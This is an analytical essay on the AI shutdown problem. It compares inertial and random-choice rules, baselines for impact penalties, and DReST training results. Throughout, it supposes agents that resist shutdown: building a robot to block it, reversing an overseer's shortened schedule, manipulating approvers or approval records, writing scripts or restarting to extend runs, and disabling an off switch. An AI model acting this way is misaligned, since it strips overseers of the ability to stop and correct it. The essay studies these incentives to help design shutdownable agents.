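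An agent with gaps may not really have competing parts. Wentworth's result shows only that a committee could produce the same choices. A single system might produce them too, for instance because its training never led it to compare runs of different lengths. A commenter on the post suggests that the committee need not be literal even in people, and that it is enough for some parts to be strong enough to block a given decision. To find out whether an agent has such parts and what their preferences are, designers would have to examine how it fills in a blank schedule or look inside the system itself.

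## Choosing at random instead of keeping the default

A blank schedule is a problem for the inertial rule, under which the agent keeps what it has. Thornley counts this against every rule based on the status quo and uses a different one. He defines an agent that lacks a preference between two options as one that chooses between them stochastically, sometimes picking one and sometimes the other. This rule gives neither option a special position, so it works whether or not a schedule already exists.

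Suppose operators install an agent on a new machine where nobody has ever set an end time, and ask it to propose one. S3, S4 and L5 are all possible. Thornley's rule for menus like this is that the agent discards any option it ranks below another available one, then chooses at random among the rest. The agent discards S3 because S4 is better, then sometimes proposes S4 and sometimes L5. The rule doesn't fix the odds, so assume they are equal. Adding ten unproductive short schedules wouldn't change these odds, because the agent would discard all ten. If an inertial agent were given a shuffled list, the same additions would make a short run much more likely.

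Random choice is also easier to recognize than keeping the default. An agent that picks a short schedule one day and a long one the next, from the same menu, shows that it has no firm preference between them. An agent that always keeps S3 may have a gap or may prefer S3, and testers have to change the default to find out which.

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth rejects random choice as a reading of "no preference" and favors the inertial reading, in which the agent keeps the option it already has. In the comments, Thornley suggests combining the two rules. The agent's preferences first narrow the menu to the acceptable options, and a tiebreaker then picks one. For example, the agent could keep its current option if that is acceptable, and otherwise choose at random among the acceptable ones.

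That deals with the blank schedule, so the missing status quo is a reason to supplement inertia rather than abandon it. But if the default is S3 and the menu adds S4 and L5, only S4 and L5 are acceptable. Under the combined rule, the agent chooses between them at random and may end up with a long run, whereas the original inertial rule would have moved it from S3 to S4. A designer who wanted to protect the shutdown day would have to reserve random choice for menus with no default.

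### The two rules in four cases

The table compares the rules when S4 and L5 are the only schedules, the agent is certain what each will bring, and switching is free:

| Situation | Inertial agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| The operators have set S4, and L5 is on offer | keeps S4 | S4 or L5 |
| Nobody has set a schedule | the rule gives no answer | S4 or L5 |
| The operators set S4, an intruder changed it to L5, and S4 is on offer | keeps L5 | S4 or L5 |
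| The operators are about to set S4, and the agent can make it L5 | leaves S4, if doing nothing counts as the default | S4 or L5 |

The random agent behaves the same way in every row because the default has no effect on it. This helps in the third row, where it undoes the intruder's work half the time, but hurts in the first, where it overturns the operators' decision just as often. An intruder could still get a long run every time by removing S4 from the available options.

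The result in the last row is worse if the agent has to give up output to make the change. Suppose replacing S4 with a long schedule takes one unit of output, which leaves the agent with L4. It has no preference between getting S4 for certain and getting L4 for certain, so it gives up the unit half the time. Thornley raises the same worry about agents that choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, and he agrees that this would be a bad result.

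He answers that competent agents never face such a choice, because they always give every shutdown time some chance. Both options then cover the same shutdown times, so Neutrality can rank them, and the one that avoids the cost ranks higher.

Thornley supports this with another case from the ice cream shop. On Mondays customers can choose a flavor or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays they must spin it but can bribe the server to bias it. Someone who is happy to spin on Monday has no good reason to pay the bribe on Tuesday. So if an agent leaves its shutdown time to chance when it could choose the time without giving anything up, it shouldn't make sacrifices to influence it. In the discussion with Wentworth, Thornley calls it a hypothesis that these features of human preference will also occur together in artificial agents.

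To apply his answer to the table, suppose every schedule has a 1 percent chance of failing, so that a short run turns out long or a long one short. Whatever the setting, a short run produces 4 units and a long one 5, and changing the setting uses up 0.01 units. A neutral agent then keeps S4 in the first and last rows, because changing it would leave 3.99 units in a short run and 4.99 in a long one. For the same reason, it keeps the intruder's L5 in the third row. When changes take effort, the random agent therefore treats an existing schedule just as the inertial agent does. It still chooses at random when the schedule is blank, because entering one number takes no more effort than entering another. If changing the setting takes no effort, it chooses at random in every row.

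Even a blank schedule may not produce a random choice if the agent has to prepare for the length it proposes. Suppose a one-day plan yields 4 units if the run stops after one day and 4.5 if it continues for a second, while a two-day plan yields 2 and 5. Neither plan is better for both lengths, so the agent has no preference under Neutrality. Neutrality+, the stronger condition, adds up the results for each length. The total is 8.5 for the one-day plan and 7 for the two-day plan, so the agent proposes one day every time. If the two-day plan yielded 3.6 units when the run stopped early, its total would be 8.6 and the agent would propose two days every time.

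Thornley accepts that agents like this have complete preferences over the options they will meet in use. The gaps in their preferences matter in training, where choices between different lengths teach them to ignore how likely each length is. After training, they choose at random only when the totals are exactly equal, so the dispute between random choice and inertia is mostly about ties. Changing the end time in a settings file and leaving it alone can easily be tied.

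### Whether the random rule removes the reason to influence defaults

If the agent expects to choose afresh between S4 and L5 at stage 2, and switching will be free, the default makes no difference to what it gets. Changing the default at stage 1 would only lose it a unit, so it strictly prefers not to. This result is stronger than the one from backward induction for the inertial agent, which had only a preferential gap between giving up the unit and keeping it. The result fails if nobody offers an alternative at stage 2, because the agent then gets whatever the default is.

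The odds-preserving swap gives the random agent a different reason to interfere. Return to the two equally likely machines, where a short run produces 3 units on the old machine and 4 on the new one, and a long run produces 5 on either. An agent that tosses a fair coin on each machine can be compared with the two earlier plans:

| Plan | Average short run | Average long run | Score with bonus *k* for a long run |
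|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the operators | 3 | 5 | 4 + *k*/2 |
| Toss a coin on each machine | 3.5 | 5 | 4.25 + *k*/2 |
| Swap | 4 | 5 | 4.5 + *k*/2 |

All three plans give a long run half the time. Tossing coins does better than following the operators on every utility function, and the swap does better than tossing coins. So although the default no longer matters, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to control its own later choices by settling in advance which machine gets the long run. Under the unanimity test or Neutrality+, it would give up as much as a quarter of a unit per run to do so.

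Thornley defends random choice against the pizza contract in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*. Under his "Caprice Rule," the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on one, and it chooses at random among the rest. Such an agent gains nothing from a contract because, in Thornley's words, the rule "already does the shift." This answers the objection that the agent wastes opportunities, but it doesn't help the two machines' operators, who are worried about the shift itself.

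Wentworth objected that the agent would have to know in advance which trades will come up. Thornley replied that it can work with probabilities, and that an agent unaware of an opportunity is under no pressure to change its preferences. He also gave an example, restated here in terms of schedules, in which a commitment doesn't help. An agent picks short with probability *p* and long otherwise. Half the time, picking long would have led to the offer of a better short schedule, and half the time picking short would have led to a better long one. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. Keeping a default, choosing at random and committing to either length therefore do equally well. If the first situation arose 60 percent of the time, committing to long would cut the missed improvements to 40 percent. So to benefit from a commitment,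 the agent needs to know which opportunities are more common, as it does with the two machines.

Thornley's paper describes a related case, which he calls managing the news. An agent has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will run for one more step and earn nothing more. If it lands the other way, one more step would earn $3, but there is an 80 percent chance that the agent is shut down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf in the second case, cutting that chance to 20 percent. With the robot, the shorter runs still earn $2, while the average for runs that include the extra step rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

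Once the coin has landed, the same agent would not pay any price to resist, so the plan works only if the agent can bind itself beforehand. Thornley expects this to be expensive. If the robot costs $1, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't build it, and on his figures any price above about 42 cents would deter the agent. He also expects the agent to use the cheapest method, which would probably be easy for people to notice. If the cheapest method were hidden, he thinks the agent would most likely commit to shutting down at once unless it received the very best news.

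These replies are less convincing for schedules than for robots. A line in a settings file that extends the run whenever a job is profitable binds the agent just as the robot does, and it takes almost no effort to write. Thornley's point about visibility still holds if operators check the file. The commitment to shut down at once may be safe, but an agent that stopped before most of its jobs would be of little use to a company.

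An agent that chooses at random may also stop doing so. Suppose that each day it can permanently commit itself to long schedules, and that committing uses no resources and doesn't affect its output for either length. It has no preference about this, so it accepts half the time. After ten days, the chance that it has not committed itself is 1 in 1,024. An inertial agent that started uncommitted would stay uncommitted. Wentworth pressed Thornley on agents that don't mind completing their preferences, and Thornley agreed that this "remains an issue."

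### What neutrality does to performance

Thorstad argues that agents like Thornley's have a high *safety tax*, meaning they give up too much performance for the safety they gain. He objects in part to how Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness, which is to compare the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. By that measure, an agent that chooses at random between S4 and L5 gets a perfect score. Its score would still be perfect if the long schedule produced 500 units, even though it would average 252 units and an output maximizer would make 500. If there were ten possible lengths and only one were productive, the agent would make about a tenth of what it could. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

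The inertial agent doesn't seek longer runs either, but its operators can make up for this. If they want the 500 units, they set the long schedule as the default and the agent keeps it. With an agent that chooses at random, they would have to remove the short schedules from its options. Under either rule, a neutral agent won't extend a run if doing so takes any effort, even the thousandth of a unit needed to send a request, so the operators have to notice for themselves when a longer run would be worthwhile.

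Thornley's case for usefulness is about how the agent spends the time it has. An agent that earns money for its user can Exploit, earning $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or Invest, earning nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Shutdown has a 1 percent chance of coming before the second step. Exploit earns more if shutdown comes that early and Invest earns more otherwise, so Neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ adds each option's total earnings in the two cases, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for Exploit and 0 + 3 = 3 for Invest, so the agent invests.

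The agent can also protect itself from damage. Thornley imagines a robot that collects trash and must cross a busy road. Crossing at once gives it an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, while waiting for a gap in the traffic gives it 3 for certain. Being hit by a car is not the same as receiving a shutdown signal, so the length of the robot's run is the same either way. The robot therefore waits, because 3 is better than an average of 2.

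These examples don't answer Thorstad, because the agent can't change how long it runs in either of them. Thornley is trying to avoid agents that extend their own run whenever it benefits them, so some of the loss is unavoidable under his design. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weak.

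The choice between Exploit and Invest also shows a drawback that Thorstad doesn't mention. Under Neutrality+, the agent ignores how likely each run length is, so it would still invest if the chance of an early shutdown were 99 percent, earning an average of 3 cents instead of $1. Thornley claims only that such agents can be useful if people keep the chance of early shutdown small. He adds that designers can make the agent act as if it assumed any fixed odds, by weighting money earned in some run lengths more than in others. If a dollar in a short run counted three times as much as a dollar in a long one, Exploit would score 4 and Invest 3. But the agent would then exploit on long schedules too, earning $1 instead of an average of $2.97. No single set of weights suits both schedules, so operators who often switch an agent between short and long runs would lose money on one or the other.

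## What counts as the default, and when it is fixed

In the inertial rule, "the default" could mean the schedule in force, the schedule the operators chose, or the schedule that would apply if the agent did not intervene. In most of the examples so far, these were the same schedule. They can differ once someone changes a schedule by mistake or corrects one. The agent's next action then depends on which of them its designers chose as the baseline, the schedule it compares the alternatives with.

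They could choose from at least five definitions:

- **In force:** the schedule the system is running on now.
- **Deployment:** the schedule it was running on when the agent started work.
- **Never acted:** the schedule there would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Do nothing:** the schedule that will apply if the agent leaves its schedule alone from now on.
- **Last approved:** the most recent schedule that an authorized person approved.

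If the baseline differs from the schedule in force, the agent has to act to keep the baseline. Suppose L5 is in force and S4 is the baseline. The agent checks whether it strictly prefers L5 to S4. There is a gap between them, so it has no strict preference and switches back to S4.

### An accident and a correction

Suppose the operators start the agent on Monday morning with S4, so it will stop on Monday evening. At 10 a.m. it installs a routine update that resets the end time to the factory setting of Tuesday evening. The schedule is now L5, though nobody wanted that. At noon the overseer finds the change, decides she no longer trusts the installation, and sets the agent to stop at 2 p.m. This new schedule is H2, for half a day and 2 units of output.

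Assume the agent can still switch to any of the three schedules without giving anything up. All three differ in length, so under POST the agent has a gap between any two of them. The table shows what the agent does if it reviews its schedule at eleven, after the accident, or at one, after the correction. The last column assumes that L5 stayed in force until the overseer stepped in.

| Baseline | At eleven, with L5 in force | At one, with H2 in force |
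|---|---|---|
| In force | keeps L5 | keeps H2 |
| Deployment | restores S4 | undoes the correction and returns to S4 |
| Never acted | restores S4 | returns to S4 if the accident prompted the correction |
| Do nothing | keeps L5 | keeps H2 |
| Last approved | restores S4 | keeps H2 |

Only the last-approved baseline leads the agent to both repair the accident and respect the overseer. Under the in-force and do-nothing baselines, the accident becomes the new default, and the agent would turn down S4 if someone offered it at eleven.

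Those two baselines differ when a change is pending. Suppose the overseer enters her order at noon, but it takes effect only when a colleague countersigns it at 12:30. At 12:15, L5 is still in force. If the agent can cancel the order without giving anything up, the in-force baseline leads it to do so, because it has a gap between L5 and H2 and L5 is the default. The do-nothing baseline already takes the order into account, so under that baseline the agent leaves the order alone.

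All this assumes that the agent gives up nothing by switching. If a neutral agent had to give up anything to switch, it would leave both the accident and the correction alone under all five definitions. But an agent gives up almost nothing by editing an end time, so the choice of baseline still matters.

### Sushi and vases

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, depending on how far the world has moved from a baseline state:

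```
total reward = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline state)
```

Here *β* is the weight on the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which corresponds to the deployment schedule. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, like the never-acted schedule. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, which is close to the do-nothing schedule.

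In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi away, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. With the other two baselines, the agent did not interfere.

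In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a safe vase counted as a departure from the baseline. This behavior is called *offsetting*, and the stepwise baseline removed it.

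The results also depended on how the researchers measured distance. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, every penalty that used the starting-state baseline kept it from doing so. With the inaction baseline, some penalties that counted only lost options led it to disable the switch, while penalties that counted any difference did not.

Designers can make these failures less severe by lowering *β*, so that a good enough result outweighs the penalty. An inertial agent under POST has no comparable parameter to adjust, so the baseline alone determines the shutdown time, even if it was badly chosen.

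*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined the incentive to interfere precisely. An agent with no task, which receives only the reward meant to prevent side effects, has this incentive if some course of action earns more than the default. We can test schedules similarly by giving the agent no work at one o'clock, with H2 in force, and seeing whether it still changes its end time. With the deployment baseline it does, so the change has nothing to do with its job.

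### Corrections that the agent provoked

The never-acted baseline leaves out everything the agent did, including accidents, which can make it seem the fairest of the five. It also leaves out everything people did *because of* the agent. The overseer chose H2 after seeing that an update had reset the schedule. If the agent had never acted, the schedule would not have been reset, she would have had nothing to correct, and S4 would still be in force. Her correction therefore looks like a departure from the baseline, and the agent reverses it.

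If she had shortened the run because of a planned power cut, she would have done the same without the agent, so the agent would keep H2. The agent therefore accepts changes unrelated to its conduct but undoes those made in response to it. Overseers often shorten a run because of something the agent did, and those are the changes they most need to keep in place.

The same thing happens when people lengthen a run. Suppose the agent does so well on Monday morning that the operators extend the run to Tuesday. Without its good work they would have left S4 alone, so the agent goes back to S4 and stops on Monday evening, just as the agent in the vase example puts the vase back on the belt.

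The post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* says the underlying mistake is that the comparison ignores a person's right to change their mind in response to the agent. It proposes comparing the real world with one where the agent does nothing but the person still acts as if they had seen what it did. The overseer then shortens the run in both worlds, so the agent keeps H2. But the post warns that if the agent isn't held responsible for what people do in response to it, it can get what it wants by manipulating them. An agent that talked its overseer into a long run would then treat the long run as its baseline.

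In the comments, the post's author raises another problem with the never-acted world. If the agent did nothing, its operators would be more likely to conclude that the design didn't work and try another one than to carry on as usual, which is what people tend to imagine. In the example, they might have switched off the idle machine by eleven on Monday morning. The never-acted schedule would then be shorter than S4, and a working agent would shut down to match what would have happened to a broken one.

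### Accidents that become the default

The stepwise do-nothing baseline avoids undoing people's corrections, but it has trouble with effects the agent has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the comparison from the beginning, as the inaction baseline does.

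The accidental reset is like the open door. At eleven, the run will be long if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to restore the old end time.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting. Closing the door is desirable because opening it was only a means to an end, while putting the vase back on the belt is undesirable because saving it was the point of the task. The paper concludes that neither kind of inaction baseline can tell these apart and that researchers need a new one. By its standard, the agent should undo the reset, which was only a by-product of its work. The overseer's correction fits neither description, because it was her decision and not an effect the agent had to achieve or avoid.

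Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where its task is complete, so that it would leave the vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it keeps collecting reward for as long as it stays on.

Restoring an old schedule can also do harm if people have come to rely on the new one. Suppose that by Monday afternoon a customer has booked the agent for Tuesday because the system showed L5. Returning to S4 corrects the accident, but the customer loses the Tuesday booking. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make this point about undoing changes in general. They find the problem less worrying over a short period, and suggest that comparing outcomes over a limited window might be a reasonable compromise. By eleven o'clock the reset is only an hour old, so reversing it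 carries little risk.

More recent work has not settled on a better baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction so that the agent is not penalized for doing nothing or penalized repeatedly for a single action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human.

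One could also define the baseline schedule as the one that would exist if a human had made all the agent's decisions. This is close to the last-approved baseline, but not identical. A human might have installed the same update on Monday morning and accidentally reset the end time in the same way, which would make L5 the baseline at eleven.

### What it means to do nothing

Both inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing, and the usual definition causes a problem for shutdown schedules. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. An agent that takes this action from now on is in effect already off. An inertial agent with that baseline would stop at once, because any longer run would differ from the baseline. The do-nothing baseline in the table therefore has to mean that the agent leaves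 its schedule alone while it carries on with its work.

What counts as the default can be ambiguous. Some systems shut a program down unless it sends a signal every few minutes to show that it is still running. If sending the signal counts as part of the agent's work, the default is the shutdown schedule in the settings file. If it counts as an action that affects the schedule, the default is a shutdown within minutes. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

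*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets a contract specify what doing nothing means, which removes the ambiguity if whoever writes the contract thinks of the signal. But under the paper's definition, an action has a side effect only if the agent can't reverse the change by itself, freely and at once, within agreed limits on time and cost. The accidental reset might not count, because the agent could easily restore the old end time, even if it never does.

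### Which baselines the agent can move

The definition of the default also affects whether an agent has a reason to influence it. The output planner with an added inertia rule would give up as much as 2 units to replace a planned S3 with L5, if whatever was in force at stage 2 stayed in force. That figure still holds for the in-force and do-nothing baselines. Under the other three baselines, the planner can foresee that its own rule would restore S3 at stage 2, so it gains nothing by changing the setting after launch.

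The two-machine swap also fails with these three baselines. The swap worked because the agent could rely on its own inertia to keep L5 on the old machine and S4 on the new one. If the baseline is the operators' plan, that inertia will instead lead the agent to restore S3 on the old machine and L5 on the new one as soon as it reviews them.

A planner that wanted a long run would therefore look for something else to influence:

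| Baseline | What the planner has a reason to influence |
|---|---|
| In force | the setting, at any time |
| Deployment | the setting before launch, or what counts as a launch |
| Never acted | the evidence about what would have happened without it |
| Do nothing | the setting, or any automatic process that will change it |
| Last approved | the people who approve schedules, or the record of what they approved |

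For example, if every restart counts as a new deployment, a planner with the deployment baseline can change the end time and then restart itself. A planner with the do-nothing baseline can write a script that extends the run automatically, so that doing nothing from then on leads to a long run.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that reduces its penalties by changing the baseline used to calculate them. The robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, but is penalized whenever its ability to reach a red button differs from what it would have been under the baseline. It can take a short route with large penalties or a long route with small ones. It does better than either if it can first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It receives a single penalty for this, then walks straight to the blue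 button. The robot never meant to go south, so the block changes only the comparison that determines its penalties.

All five baselines also depend on the old schedule still being available. If the agent first reviews the reset on Tuesday morning, it can't restore a schedule that ended on Monday evening. A planner could therefore benefit from putting off the review, whichever baseline its designers chose.

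### When the default is fixed

The earlier the operators fix the default, the less the agent can influence it. If they fix it before the agent can act, the agent has no stage 1, although an earlier version of the agent or another program that schedules its work might still have one.

When the default is fixed at launch, the order of the startup steps determines whether the agent chooses it. If the launcher writes the end time and then starts the agent, the default is already in place. If the agent starts first and fills in its own settings, it chooses the default itself, perhaps only a second before the default is fixed.

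Other systems set a time limit for each task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant that acts on its own to have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, a user asks for help with a business trip, and the assistant drafts a scope that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for the bookings. It then asks the user whether the scope looks right. The assistant therefore proposes its own time limit, subject to the user's approval. An agent that does this for hundreds of tasks has hundreds of small chances to influence its default, as well as the long-term perspective that the odds-preserving swap requires.

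Separate tasks also raise the question of when to start comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. If the comparison restarts with each task, Tuesday's baseline includes everything that happened during Monday's task. The agent would then leave the overseer's corrections from Monday in place, but it would also leave Monday's accidents unrepaired.

A schedule can also expire unless someone renews it. Suppose a job takes a hundred days, and each approval has a 1 percent chance of letting through a schedule that is too long. With a single approval at launch, there is a 1 percent chance that the schedule is wrong for all hundred days. With a fresh approval every day, the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 63 percent, but each mistake lasts only a day. The average is one bad day in both cases. Daily approval is better if a long stretch under the wrong schedule does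 disproportionate harm, and worse if a single bad day is enough to cause a disaster.

The error rate may not stay the same, however. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to confirm everything automatically. If daily approvals raised the error rate to 3 percent, the average would be three bad days in 100. Prefilling the form with the previous day's schedule would make this worse, because one mistake could then carry over from day to day.

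### What counts as approval

The last-approved baseline did best in the example, and Benavoli and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They argue that a person's preference about shutdown depends on the instruction they give, so someone who tells the agent to shut down or stay on wants it to do that. An approved schedule therefore shows what somebody wanted, unlike an end time that an update reset by accident.

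OpenAI's rules similarly give no authority by default to the output of software tools or the assistant's own earlier messages, so neither an update nor the agent could approve a schedule. OpenAI also recommends recording the scope in a fixed format with a field for the latest time, which would let the agent look up what someone approved.

It is hard to decide what counts as the default. Suppose an engineer approves the update on Monday morning without reading the notes, which mention that it resets the end time. In one sense the engineer approved L5. Or suppose the overseer means to type 2 days and types 20. An inertial agent that looked only at the last entry in the record would keep the 20 days. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and to check with the user before doing anything consequential if the user may have made a mistake.

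It also matters who can approve a change. OpenAI allows only the original user or developer to approve a change of scope. If an inertial agent followed this literally and the overseer was neither, H2 would not count as approved, and the agent would go back to S4.

### When no schedule is recorded

A new machine has no recorded schedule, so the in-force, deployment and last-approved baselines are all missing. An agent following the inertial rule then has no schedule to keep. The never-acted baseline doesn't help either, because the schedule field would also be blank if the agent had never acted.

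The do-nothing baseline is always defined, because something will happen if the agent leaves the end-time field blank. What happens depends on the software. Some programs might treat a blank end time as no limit, so an inertial agent would run until someone switched it off and would turn down every schedule with an end. Others might not start. Either way, a programmer set the first default by deciding how to handle blank fields, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about shutdown.

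Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant whose timer has run out stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If the same rule applied to a blank schedule, the agent would have no permission to run until someone approved a schedule. But if the agent had to request its first schedule, as the assistant does when it drafts a scope for the business trip, it couldn't be completely inactive. It would be proposing its own default when no earlier default constrained it.

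## What experiments with trained agents and language models show

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether inertia gives an agent a reason to shape its default. Such an experiment would need an agent known to keep defaults, an earlier stage where it could change one by giving up something measurable, and a similar agent without the inertia for comparison. Researchers have tested parts of the argument separately, including whether language models keep defaults and whether agents will give anything up to change when they shut down.

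### What a direct test would involve

The three schedules from the running example would be enough for this test. Testers would first give the agent S3 and offer it L5, then give it L5 and offer it S3. An inertial agent with a gap between them keeps what it has both times. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar reversal for measuring status quo bias in language models. A model chooses between two options, one labeled the status quo, and then chooses again after the label moves to the other. The model shows the bias if it favors whichever option has the label. Testers should also offer S4 to an agent that has L5, because an agent that was indifferent between S3 and L5 would accept.

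The testers would then announce S3 as the default and let the agent pay to have L5 instead. In some trials they would promise a free offer of L5 at stage 2, and in others they would say that no offer was coming. The table gives the most output that each agent has reason to give up:

| Agent | Free offer of L5 promised | No offer coming |
|---|---|---|
| Output planner with added inertia | 2 | 2 |
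| Output planner without inertia | 0 | 2 |
| Inertial agent with a gap | 0 | 0 |

The trials with a promised offer isolate the effect of inertia, because only the planner that would later reject L5 has a reason to pay now. When no offer is coming, both planners pay, which shows only that they prefer a long run. Further trials could offer the two-machine swap, which an agent with a gap might accept even if it refused to pay for either change alone.

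Testers could check whether the agent foresees its own inertia by asking it at stage 1 what it would do with the later offer, then comparing its answer with what it does. Telling the agent that it always keeps defaults would be easier, but would test only whether it can reason from a rule it has just read.

### Whether language models keep defaults

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven language models on two games for groups of four. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which loses value if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens towards a target of 60, and loses the contribution if the group falls short. The researchers filled in a number for the model in advance and varied the sentence that introduced it. They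 measured how much more likely the model was to choose that number than when they left the answer blank.

A value of 0.5 in the table means that filling in the number raised its probability by 50 percentage points, averaged over the models and the numbers tested:

| What the sentence told the model | Taking game | Contributing game |
|---|---|---|
| The number is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
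| The number is pre-filled, and you may keep it or not | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The number is the default, but pick whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Language models often keep defaults, but how often depends heavily on the wording. One of the numbers in the taking game was 26, which a player has no strategic reason to choose. A Qwen model chose it with probability 0.27 under the first wording, 0.90 under the second and 0.00 under the third. GPT-5.1 chose it more than 90 percent of the time under all four wordings, and a Llama model almost never did. But in the contributing game, the same Llama model nearly always followed a default that differed from its usual choice.

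This is weaker support for the inertial rule than it may seem. Bewley's rule depends on what the agent prefers and what the default is, not on how someone describes the default. The models also followed defaults more when these conflicted with the choice they would most often have made without a default. In the taking game, a conflicting default raised the probability of choosing the pre-filled number by 0.58 on average, against 0.25 for a matching one. Part of that difference arises because a number the model already favors has less probability left to gain. Still, a model that gives up its usual choice for a pre-filled one doesn't look much like an agent that keeps a default only when it prefers nothing else. It may be treating the number as advice, though Montero-Porras and colleagues leave the cause open.

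Defaults also had less effect when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30. A menu of shutdown schedules is usually short too, so the effect on schedules might be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers studied single decisions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the GPT models. They could include only models whose answer probabilities were available, which excluded Claude and Gemini. They also cite a 2026 study by Cherep and colleagues, in which AI agents sometimes responded to defaults and other nudges much more strongly than people do.

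Inertia is harder for an agent to foresee if it depends on wording. Suppose an output planner keeps its default with probability *p* and otherwise takes the most productive schedule on offer. If L5 will be available later, replacing a default of S3 with L5 is worth 2*p* units to the planner. A Gemma model chose the pre-filled 26 with probability 0.99 under the second wording and 0.49 under the third. A planner that kept its schedule at those rates would give up as much as 1.98 units to change its default in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so at stage 1 it would need to know how its operators would phrase the offer at stage 2. The researchers did not ask the models to predict their own choices, and they say they had not predicted the effects of the wording themselves.

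### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown time

The best evidence on whether agents will pay to change their shutdown time comes from attempts to train them not to. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and the reward for a coin falls if the agent has already chosen runs of that length often:

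```
reward for a coin = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m
```

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. The current run is number *i* in the series, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length as this one. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has started the series by choosing ten long runs. Another long run would multiply its reward by about 0.59, and a short one by about 1.69.

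The agent can't tell which run in the series it is playing, so it can't deliberately alternate between long and short runs. The researchers prove that its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability, then collect as much as possible in the time it has. They call the training method *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST.

They score the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths:

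```
Neutrality = −Σ p(length) × log2 p(length)
```

When an agent has two lengths to choose from, it scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, 0 if it always chooses the same one, and 0.47 if it chooses the longer one 90 percent of the time.

Cullen and colleagues later trained agents based on neural networks, using two standard learning algorithms, and tested them in grids that they had not met in training. The table compares DReST with an ordinary reward for collecting coins. (The researchers call agents with the ordinary reward "default agents", which has nothing to do with keeping defaults.)

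| Test | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example grid, simple agents | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Example grid, simple agents | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New grids, neural networks | ordinary | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.00 |
| New grids, neural networks | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.77 |

The DReST agents collected a larger share of the coins in the new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting their behavior too closely to the training grids.

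Designers of more advanced agents may not know *m*, the most an agent could achieve in a run of each length. To test training without *m*, the first group of researchers stopped dividing by it and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. That is a fairly loose standard, since an agent that chose one length 89 percent of the time would score about 0.5.

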